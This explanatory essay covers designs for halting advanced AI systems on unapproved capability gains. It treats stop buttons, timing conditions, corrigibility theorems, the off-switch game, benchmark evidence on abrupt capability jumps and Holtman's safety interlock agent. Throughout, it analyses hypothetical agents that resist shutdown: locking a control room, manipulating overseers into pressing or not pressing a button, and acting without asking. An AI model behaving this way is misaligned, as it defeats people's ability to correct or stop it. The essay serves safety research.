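# Designs for halting advanced AI systems on unapproved capability gains

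## The stop button and the time it needs

A stop control is any means by which authorised people can stop an AI system. The simplest kind is a stop button, which someone presses to make the system stop acting. A stop control may halt the system's actions, its training (the process that builds its abilities from data) or its use by customers, and stopping one of these can leave the others running.

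The idea of a stop button is about as old as the computer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing spoke of keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". Those moments are hard to pick if the machine changes quickly. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the subtitle of *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers".

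A stop button can fail because the system gains abilities faster than people respond, or because the system acts to keep them from using it. The two problems are connected because people must complete a halt before the system becomes able to prevent it.

### From a gain in ability to a halt

A capability gain is a rise in what a system can do, whether it comes from training, learning in use, new tools or more resources. Some gains bring an unapproved capability, one that the people responsible have not assessed and allowed. A stop button is useful in such cases only if someone notices the gain, judges whether it is dangerous, decides to stop the system and then stops it.

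Noticing a capability gain depends on tests, which can miss it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats a model's danger as something testers can only estimate, and derives the chance that testing detects the crossing of a danger threshold and the expected lag before it does. The lag is averaged only over the crossings that tests detect, so a testing programme that misses many crossings can still have a short average lag.

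Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, says that people must be able to judge well whether to shut a system down, and must then act on their judgment. He warns that either step could fail, because the system may be hard to assess and its owners may want to keep benefiting from it. That temptation probably grows when shutdown matters most, since a system that has become much more capable has usually become more valuable too.

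Speed is a separate difficulty. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, considers hypothetical machines that match or exceed people at general problem solving. He argues that if such an agent gained power or intelligence rapidly and unexpectedly, it might innovate too fast for its overseers to press the stop button, or correct it in any other way, in time. Even overseers with good judgment and good faith could then reach the right decision too late.

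Engineers who protect fast machinery divide the time needed to stop it into stages. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a study of protection at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, splits the response into the time needed to detect an abnormal condition, evaluate it, send the signal, operate the actuator (the device that does the stopping) and bring the machine to its protected state. Some beam failures produce an unacceptable state within one or a few turns of the beam around the ring, so fast hardware has to detect them and extract the beam. Others happen too fast for any system to detect them, decide what to do and act. The car safety standard ISO 26262, as summarised in *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), similarly requires that detecting a fault and reaching a safe state take less time than the fault takes to cause a hazardous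 event.

An automatic halt keeps most of these parts, but no person acts between the measurement and the halt. A test or monitor produces a reading. If the reading meets the condition for a halt, called the trigger, a command goes to an actuator, which carries it out. Someone also holds restart authority, the power to decide whether and on what conditions the halted system may run again.

A safety interlock is a mechanism that stops a machine when a specified condition is met. A tripwire is a test or monitor that shuts a system down when it detects a sign of danger. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a specified action must follow, though people may still have to take that action. A halt by default stops the system at the end of a fixed period unless someone renews its permission.

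### The timing condition

The window for halting a system is the time the system takes to go from the level of ability at which a test can detect the gain to the level at which it can prevent its own halt. Response time, the time from a capability gain to a completed halt, has to be shorter than this window.

In the worst case the system passes the detectable level just after a test. Nobody can notice until the next test, a full interval later, and people then need time to judge, decide and act. The condition is therefore:

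*test interval + time to judge, decide and halt < window*

For steady growth, where ability doubles in a constant time, the length of the window is a matter of counting doublings:

*window = doubling time × log₂(unstoppable level ÷ detectable level)*

Suppose, for illustration, that the unstoppable level is four times the detectable one, or two doublings above it. If developers test every three months and need one month to decide on and complete a halt, the response takes up to four months.

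If ability doubles every four months, the window is eight months and the overseers have four months to spare. One failed test still leaves them enough time, since catching the gain on the second attempt leads to a halt after seven months. Two failures in a row delay the halt to ten months, which is too late.

If ability doubles every three days, the window between the detectable level and the unstoppable one is six days. With tests some ninety days apart, the chance that any test falls inside the window is about one in fifteen. A system that passes the detectable level just after a test becomes unstoppable twelve weeks before the next one. Even if a test does fall inside the window, the month of deliberation is several times longer than the window itself. If a system jumps from below the detectable level to above the unstoppable one between two tests, there is no window.

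An automatic halt removes the month spent deciding but leaves the three months between tests unchanged. The table assumes that the automatic halt takes no time, and adds an intermediate growth rate to show where automation changes the outcome.

| Ability doubles every | Window | People decide (up to 4 months) | Automatic halt (up to 3 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | In time | In time |
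| 1.75 months | 3.5 months | Too late | In time |
| 3 days | 6 days | Too late | Too late |
| Jump between tests | None | Too late | Too late |

When people decide whether to halt the system, the scheme can handle any doubling time longer than two months. Automating the halt lowers that limit only to a month and a half. Daily tests lower it further, to about half a month, even with the month of deliberation. Daily tests and an automatic halt together lower it to half a day. The same calculation applies to a halt by default, with the period of permission replacing the test interval, because a system that makes its gain just after a renewal runs until the permission expires.

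Another remedy is to stop earlier. The safety margin is the distance between the level that triggers a halt and the level that is dangerous. Overseers can widen it by setting the trigger lower, provided that their tests can detect the gain there, but this causes more false halts, in which there was no danger. Each halving of the trigger level adds one doubling time to the window, which is four months when growth is slow and three days when it is fast. If capability doubles every three days, a four-month response requires a margin of forty doublings, a ratio of about a trillion, and no test could detect the beginnings of a dangerous ability that far below the dangerous level.

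The formula can overstate how much time overseers have. It assumes a constant doubling time, so if growth speeds up, a doubling time taken from past measurements will give too long a window. It also treats ability as a single number, but a system might score modestly on most tests and already be strong in the one ability that lets it avoid a halt. Conitzer instead represents a system as a list of separate capabilities, which better captures this difficulty.

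### Where the gain comes from

When to test depends on the source of the gain. If the gain comes with a new model version, the developer controls when it arrives and can test the version before putting it to use. A big step between versions is then tolerable, unless it is so large that the first test already means running an unstoppable system. In his attempt at a safety proof, Conitzer explicitly assumes this won't happen. He requires that before developers try any dangerous system, they have tried and finished evaluating a weaker one that is still strong enough to set off the safeguard, a condition he calls "fair warning".

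Checks are harder to schedule for gains during a run, because a system may improve while it trains or works, without a release date to prompt a check. The timing condition applies most directly to these gains, so overseers need to monitor the system at intervals shorter than the window for stopping it.

A model can also gain capabilities without itself changing, when someone connects it to other software or gives it more computers. Holtman's measure of an agent's power includes such gains because it counts the ability to achieve goals, whatever mixture of intelligence and resources lies behind it. These gains arrive in one step, so a doubling time doesn't describe them, and the sensible rule is to test at every connection. That rule would still miss some gains. Conitzer points out that a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, may give an existing system a new ability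 without any action by its operators.

### Why a system may resist a halt

The unstoppable level would matter less if no system ever had a reason to prevent its own halt. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine can have such a reason because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This is the standard reply to commentators who have argued that a machine would first have to be programmed with an instinct for self-preservation. A machine with the objective of fetching coffee fails if someone switches it off on the way. If it is intelligent enough to work that out, keeping the switch out of reach becomes a step in fetching the coffee. The argument doesn't depend on fear of death, and Russell also applies it to curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi.

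Conitzer argues that this undermines any plan to assess a system's general ability and shut it down if that ability is dangerously high, because by then the system may already be able to prevent the shutdown. He also cites modest experimental support, though it falls far short of a system disabling a switch. Researchers found that game-playing agents trained to seek novelty avoided dying, even though nobody had rewarded them for staying alive. Dying only returned them to the start, but they avoided it because the start had become too familiar.

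*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a collection of arguments from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, goes further. It argues that training an AI to be more capable works against getting it to accept correction, because solving hard problems is largely a matter of finding ways round obstacles, and a programmer's safeguards are obstacles like any others. Russell is a little more careful, saying that "more or less" any definite objective creates the incentive. Conitzer's proposal relies on an exception, an AI whose goal is to be shut down.

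### Corrigibility

A corrigible system does not resist being corrected or shut down. Under the stricter definition in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the system tolerates and preferably assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Such a system would change the deadline in the timing condition. People would no longer have to act before it became able to prevent a halt, but they would still have to act before it did irreversible damage by mistake.

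Soares and colleagues formalize the problem with an agent that has a shutdown button and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. The scoring rule should make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should otherwise pursue its normal task, and any agents it builds should also obey the button. The obvious approach is to use one score for normal operation and another for shutting down after a press. Soares and colleagues prove that this approach fails if the shutdown score is too low or too high.

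An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the agent scores 10 for finishing its task, people press the button half the time, and shutting down on command scores *c*. Its expected score is 5 + 0.5*c*.

- Give the agent an option that costs one point and cuts the chance of a press to one in ten. That option is worth 8.1 + 0.1*c*, which is the better choice whenever *c* is below 7.75.
- Give it an option that costs one point and raises the chance of a press to nine in ten. That option is worth 0.9 + 0.9*c*, which is the better choice whenever *c* is above 10.25.

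In between, the agent gains nothing from either kind of interference. Soares and colleagues therefore suggest setting the shutdown score, *c*, to the best score available without a press, which is 10 in this example. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that this balance holds only for a moment, because the agent's prospects change. If a setback cuts the value of the task from 10 to 4, the agent gains by getting its button pressed whenever *c* exceeds 4.25, and *c* is still 10. It might then frighten its overseers into pressing the button.

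Soares and colleagues do not favor penalties for interference either. They argue that a penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to search for ways of misleading people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They would rather build a system that never searches for them.

Later work has mostly sharpened the difficulty. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems, which suggest that agents meeting a few seemingly harmless conditions will often interfere with the button, either to prevent a press or to cause one, even when doing so has drawbacks for them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a class of decision problems in which the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its own reward. This result does not rule out designs that use something other than a single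 reward function.

It is debatable how far these results apply to real systems, because they concern idealised agents that maximise a score, and nothing in the design of present-day language models obviously corresponds to that. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* compares the idealised agent to the frictionless slope of a physics textbook, and argues that people who cannot solve the simple case should expect more trouble with the complicated one. This is a fair warning, but it is weaker as a prediction, since a complicated system may lack the feature that makes the simple one difficult.

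### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a robot that has the goal of serving a human's interests but is uncertain what those interests are. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The payoff from acting is the action's value to the human, which may be negative, and the payoff from being off is zero.

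Russell illustrates this with a numerical example. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice approves in the 60% of cases where the value is positive, and the average value in those cases is 30. In the rest she refuses, and the value is zero. Asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Rob does better by letting her decide.

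The general theorem is that a robot of this kind never does worse by deferring to a human who approves exactly those actions that benefit her. If the robot also thinks the action could be good or bad, deferring is strictly the best choice. The robot treats a press of the switch as information about what the human wants.

A robot that is certain of a human's interests has reason to defer to her only if she never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

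Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a small chance of human error can be enough to make Rob act without asking. If Rob is more confident and thinks the hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. But if there is a small probability *ε* that Alice's answer misrepresents her preferences, because Rob mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself, the value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41*ε*. Once *ε* passes about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. If Rob were even more confident, this threshold would be lower.

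Neth's other objection is that an AI agent may not value learning. The theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly when evidence arrives. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally avoid information, because the information may mislead it. Revising beliefs perfectly is also computationally intractable in general, so a real agent could at best approximate it, and a sensible agent would allow for its own errors.

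He also distinguishes deferring from learning. An agent that only learns from the answer can hear "no" and go ahead anyway, an option that a deferring agent gives up. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said.

The off-switch game still shows that uncertainty about human wishes can give an agent a reason to leave its switch alone. Neth agrees that such an agent might defer most of the time but denies that this is guaranteed, and a single failure to defer could be catastrophic when an action is irreversible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) had already found that an agent with a mistaken model of what people value need not obey a shutdown command. As *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes, the off-switch game's result also applies only to an agent that is already trying to serve a human's interests, and nobody yet knows how to build one reliably.

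## How gradual capability change has been

The timing condition compares response time with the speed of capability growth, so a designer needs to know how fast capabilities have grown and whether they sometimes jump. Average scores across many tests have risen fairly steadily since 2024, but scores on some individual tests have gone from near zero to well over 50% within months.

### Two measures of general ability

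A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. It stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, which makes long trends hard to follow. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gets round this with a method from school testing that compares pupils who sat different papers. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the scores it has, assuming that

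*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between capability scores are meaningful.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability with a 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR timed experts on software and research tasks lasting from one second to sixteen hours. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the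 human time at which the curve crosses 50%, not the time the model itself runs.

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen in nearly a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) in September 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that growth sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. METR's horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019, and every 129 days on the trend since 2023, according to Globaia, a site that charts AI progress. The two measures agree well. When Epoch launched the index, it estimated that a 5-point gain roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon, and a 5-point gain takes about 130 days at 14 points a year.

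The newest ECI figure is above the trend line. Globaia, using Epoch's data, puts the record at 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. GPT-5, released fifteen months earlier, scored 150, so the record has risen by about 19 points a year since then. One model is weak evidence that the trend has steepened, especially since Epoch refits the whole index when new results come in, which can shift earlier scores by a few points.

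METR's measure can't settle how gradual capability change has been, because it has too few tasks that are hard enough for the strongest models. Its estimates reached roughly 17 hours in April 2026, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Estimates below 16 hours seem reliable. When METR (2026) revised its task suite and re-estimated 14 models, the new values generally fell within the old margins of error. But the newsletter Understanding AI points out that the method needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it passes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest. The newsletter concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

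*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolates a horizon of 87 hours for the next model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, up from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That is nearly three doublings, whereas a rise from 12 hours to 17 would be half a doubling. Overseers who relied on the horizon alone would not have known which of these rises had happened.

### Steps between one model and the next

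Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company, so it smooths over the steps between a single developer's successive models, which are the ones that matter for a halt. Comparing a model's Epoch score with that of the developer's previous best model in the table gives a rough size for some of the largest steps.

| Developer | Step | Days between releases | Gain in points | Equivalent at 14 points a year |
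|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 4.8 | 4 months |
| OpenAI | o1-mini to o1 | 96 | 6.0 | 5 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3 | 87 | 6.3 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek | V3 to R1 | 25 | 6.6 | 6 months |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick to Muse Spark | 367 | 19.5 | 17 months |

Between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and June 2026, the largest single rise in the record was 6.6 points, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini. After o1, no step exceeded 3.2 points, which is comparable to the uncertainty in a single score (Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166). Meta's step was much larger because the company had fallen behind and then caught up in one release, while the frontier kept rising at its usual pace. A company that rarely trains new models or starts from behind can therefore take a large step even when the frontier rises smoothly.

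Release dates are also a poor guide to when a developer first had a capability. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Anyone who tested only at release would have seen the combined gain of several models at once.

### Abrupt changes on single tests

The index can rise smoothly while a particular score rises sharply, because benchmarks differ in slope. In Epoch's example, a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a steeper benchmark made up of abstract puzzles. At 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

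FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, fits this account reasonably well. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. The models came out less than seven months apart. Their ECI scores differ by 12.5 points, so a steep benchmark could produce most of that change without any jump in general ability.

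ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain this way. It consists of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the model has to work out by playing. The best system scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, as Buntz reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, that climb would have taken about 28 points, or two years of growth at the trend rate. The comparison is loose because ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency as well as success, but a steep slope alone seems unlikely to account for the whole change. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model "a noticeable step-function change".

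There was little warning of Astra's result in the scores of OpenAI's earlier models. On the same official test, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 7.8%. Astra followed eight weeks later and scored 62.7%. A developer tracking these scores could have seen at 7.8% that performance was starting to rise, but nothing in the two earlier results indicated how large the next increase would be.

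Cyber skill is more relevant than skill at games or mathematics to whether a system could escape a halt. In this area too, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in 2026 that two of that year's models had exceeded the trends it had fitted to earlier ones.

### Gains without new training

Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day because it was tested with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that presents the games to the model, passes back its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own products to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories.

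OpenAI had already shown the effect on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. This raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the test for a low score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also support the finding.

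They also show that the harness can affect scores more than the amount of reasoning compute does. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points higher than it scored at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The better runs also cost less.

The model received no further training between these two results. It already had the ability, and the Standard harness brought out only part of it. A system can therefore pass a test in a plain harness even if it is well above the halt trigger in normal use, and a customer or engineer can later bring out the rest of the ability by changing a setting.

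Some of the gain may come from tools the system builds itself. In another ARC Prize trial, Astra could write and run code, and it built separate tools for each game, including maze solvers, planners and small software libraries. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and an overseer should also test the two together.

### Predicting a particular ability

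The debate over whether abilities appear suddenly predates these models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) replied that many such jumps come from how the tests are scored. Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer and earns a mark only if every digit is right. As a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 80% to 98%, its score jumps from about 11% to about 82%.

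Schaeffer's argument explains many of the early cases. It is also useful to testers, because a score that gives partial credit can show progress while the all-or-nothing score is still near zero. But the argument is less reassuring about danger. If a harmful task succeeds only when every step succeeds, the harm does arrive suddenly, and the all-or-nothing score is the one that reflects it.

Later work has improved prediction in some cases but has not made it reliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, uses its single scale to make simple forecasts of future capabilities. Once Epoch knows a benchmark's difficulty and slope, it can also roughly predict the score of a model with a given ECI. But it can estimate difficulty and slope only from models that score in the middle of the benchmark's range. When every system scores below 1%, as on ARC-AGI-3 at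 its launch, the scores are consistent with models solving the benchmark in six months or only after years. Lourie and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), reviewed attempts to predict large models' task scores from small ones and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases.

Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI even if it is very capable in its speciality. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) makes a similar point about METR's time-horizon measure, which is based on software and research tasks, although ability varies greatly between types of task. An overseer concerned about one dangerous ability therefore has to test for that ability.

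### Could AI research make growth abrupt?

People did most of the research behind these trends. The debate over fast and slow "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, is largely about what happens when AI systems take over that research. On the fast view, each improvement speeds up the next. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate would take only months.

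On the slow view, research needs several things at once, so speeding up one leaves the others as bottlenecks. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only one part of research labour, and that labour is useless without computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and larger training runs and more data account for the rest. If algorithms made up 70% of progress and improved a quarter faster, overall progress would speed up by less than a fifth.

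The strongest evidence for a larger effect comes from inside Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. Growth on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

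All this happened while AI was still mainly assisting researchers. METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report in May for overlooking substantial acceleration before full automation, and METR's later findings support that criticism.

The number should be treated with caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and because growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, according to METR's caveats as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Adding other companies' models cuts the speed-up from 1.9 times to 1.4. In METR's view, this may be because Anthropic was catching up or because the other companies had tuned their earlier models to these benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating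 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster, but accepts that redacting them makes METR's work harder to check.

Even if the pace has doubled, it need not keep rising. A one-time improvement in how researchers work would lift growth to a new steady rate, whereas a self-sustaining process would keep raising it. Globaia says 2027 would bring about two years' worth of progress at the old pace if the present speed holds, and four to five if each gain speeds the next, according to a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. METR's data cannot yet distinguish the two, and neither can the usual test for acceleration, which looks for a single date when the slope changes. Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration may be more continuous and need other methods to detect.

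METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the following twelve months, which favours the self-sustaining reading, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. According to Globaia, Scheme argues that a single larger training run could instead have produced the jump, which would leave a true speed-up of 1.2 to 1.5 times. Both readings remain open.

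The forecasters' record is a reason to leave a wide margin. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the group's date for the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because the group had become less confident of early research speed-ups. In August 2026, even the group's most bullish member gave less than a 4% chance to progress as fast as METR reported in November. In the group's new forecast after that report, all six forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

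### The largest gain between two tests

A designer at a leading company can treat the model-to-model gains in general ability over the past two years as the minimum to plan for. One model gained more than 6 ECI points, which is a little over one doubling of METR's horizon by Epoch's rough conversion. The fourfold safety margin in the earlier worked example is two doublings, or about 10 points. OpenAI's step to o1 would have fit within that margin, but Meta's step of 19.5 points would have exceeded it. A company that rarely trains new models therefore needs either a much wider margin or tests on unfinished models during training.

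Faster capability growth has left less time to respond. At 14 points a year the horizon doubles in a little over four months, and at the 29 points METR measured inside Anthropic it would double in about two. Two months is the limit in the earlier example for a scheme with quarterly tests and a month of deliberation. The conversion is rough, since Epoch derived it from older models and Anthropic uses its own version of the index, but a company whose models improved that fast would have no room for even one missed detection.

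No comparable limit exists for a particular ability. The designer should assume that a score near zero may be followed by a score above the trigger in the next model, and that a better harness may raise the score by as much again without any training. It is therefore reasonable to hope that Conitzer's "fair warning" condition, under which a weaker system sets off the safeguard before anyone tries a dangerous one, holds for general ability, but unsafe to assume that it holds for any single skill. Testers can make an early warning more likely by giving partial credit, using the strongest harness available and testing again whenever the harness changes. Because the first test involves running the new model, the model's access to tools and other resources needs to be limited before that test begins.

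## An agent that stops when its power passes a limit

Testing a system at intervals leaves gaps in which a sudden gain can go unnoticed. A machine that plans ahead already forecasts how much it will achieve, so engineers could close the gaps by checking that forecast before every action and stopping the machine when it is too high. Holtman specified such a machine in 2021 and called it the safety interlock agent. It exists as a set of definitions that don't specify the type of learning system, so that they also apply to hypothetical systems far more capable than today's.

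### The learning world and the planning world

The specification uses two models. One, the learning world, is the environment in which the agent acts, which for a working machine is the real world. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. The agent records these transitions, and its learning system turns the record into a prediction function, *L*, which gives the probability of each possible next state for any state and action. Holtman calls the learning reasonable once *L* approximates the environment's real behavior well enough.

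The planning world is a simulation that the agent rebuilds at every step. It starts from the present state, uses *L* to predict the result of each action, and scores those results with a reward function, *R*. The agent searches for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the most reward in the simulation. It then performs in the real world the action that this policy gives for the present state.

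Counterfactual planning means deliberately making the agent's simulation inaccurate in some respect that makes the agent safer. For example, an agent that simulates only the next hundred steps will never work to gain an ability that would become useful only after that, even though it goes on acting indefinitely.

The quantity the agent maximises in the planning world is the expected discounted sum of future reward:

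*U_p = expected value of (R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)*

Here *R₀* is the reward at the current step, *R₁* the reward at the next step, and so on. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At *γ* = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value.

Holtman treats this sum as a measure of power, whereas machine learning researchers usually treat it as a measure of intelligence. Holtman follows the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1938 defined power as the ability to achieve intended effects. By this definition, an agent can gain power by acquiring a second factory as well as by reasoning better.

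### The stopping rule

The agent has two modes, go and stop. In go mode it follows its best plan. It changes to stop mode if any of these conditions holds:

- someone has pressed the stop button
- the agent has run for more than *T_max* steps
- *U_p* is greater than *U_max*

The button lets people stop the agent when they notice something wrong. The time limit halts it by default, in case those people can no longer act, and the design includes no way to renew the limit. The power limit is meant for gains in power too fast for anyone to respond to.

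Once halted, the agent performs a null action at every later step. Holtman suggests that a more advanced design could instead follow a prepared shutdown routine, which would be essential for a machine that was, say, holding up a load. The rule does not stop the learning system, so a builder who also wanted learning to end would have to arrange that separately. The rule also gives the agent no way to resume, so any restart must come from outside it.

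For example, an agent might run a paperclip factory with *γ* = 0.9 and *U_max* = 100 (invented figures). If it receives the same reward at every step, the discounted sum is ten times that reward, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

| What the agent's best plan relies on | Reward per step | *U_p* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual process | 5 | 50 | Runs |
| A new method the agent has worked out | 20 | 200 | Stops |
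| Cheaper materials from a supplier | 12 | 120 | Stops (false halt) |
| A harmful way of getting materials | 9 | 90 | Runs |

The new method may or may not be dangerous, but nobody has approved it, and people can examine it while the factory is idle. The cheaper materials trigger a false halt because *U_p* counts every improvement in the agent's prospects, even those unrelated to its abilities. The harmful plan passes because *U_p* measures how much the agent expects to achieve, but not how it plans to achieve it. The interlock limits the scale of what the agent can do and allows any plan below that limit.

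### Why the agent has no direct reason to interfere

The interlocks exist in the learning world but not in the planning world. If someone presses the stop button in the simulation, the simulated agent keeps working.

Suppose the factory agent predicts a one-in-five chance that someone will press the button before the next step. It can keep working, which earns 5 now, or spend this step locking the control room, which earns nothing but rules out a press. If nobody presses the button, it expects to earn another 45 in later steps. A planner whose simulation includes the effect of the button values working at 5 + 0.8 × 45 = 41 and locking the room at 45, so it locks the room. In the interlock agent's simulation, a press changes nothing, so the agent keeps working because that is worth 50 and locking the room is still worth 45.

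The same reasoning applies to the power limit. The interlock agent's simulation doesn't include the limit, so the agent has no reason to choose plans that keep its forecast just below 100 or to distort the calculation. A planner that simulated the limit would have a reason to do either.

The interlock agent has no shutdown score to balance, unlike the agent in Soares and colleagues' work on corrigibility. It also neither seeks nor avoids being halted, whereas Conitzer proposes an AI whose goal is to be turned off.

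An obvious objection is that the interlocks reduce the agent's total reward, so a sufficiently intelligent agent will see this and remove them. Holtman answers that this treats two agents as one. Only the simulated agent maximises *R*. The agent in the real world just carries out the actions its policy prescribes, and if someone insists on describing it as maximising a reward, the fitting reward is one point for every action that matches its own policy. He acknowledges that this trick can make any behaviour look rational. It doesn't prove that the agent is safe, but it shows that intelligence alone gives the agent no reason to want its interlocks gone, since such a reason would have to come from the simulation.

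### Catching a sudden gain

The usefulness of the power limit depends on when the agent checks it. Suppose one new observation completes the agent's understanding of a better method, and *U_p* jumps from 50 to 200. If the agent uses the new figure to set its mode before acting, it never takes an action under the new plan. If the mode changes only at the following step, the agent takes one action under that plan, which might be enough to send instructions that nobody can withdraw.

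The formulas for the action and the mode are consistent with running the check either before or after the agent acts. Holtman is clearer when explaining how the rule works, writing that if a plan is too promising, the interlock stops the agent "before it can even take the first step". A builder should therefore treat this order as part of the specification and release no action until the check has finished.

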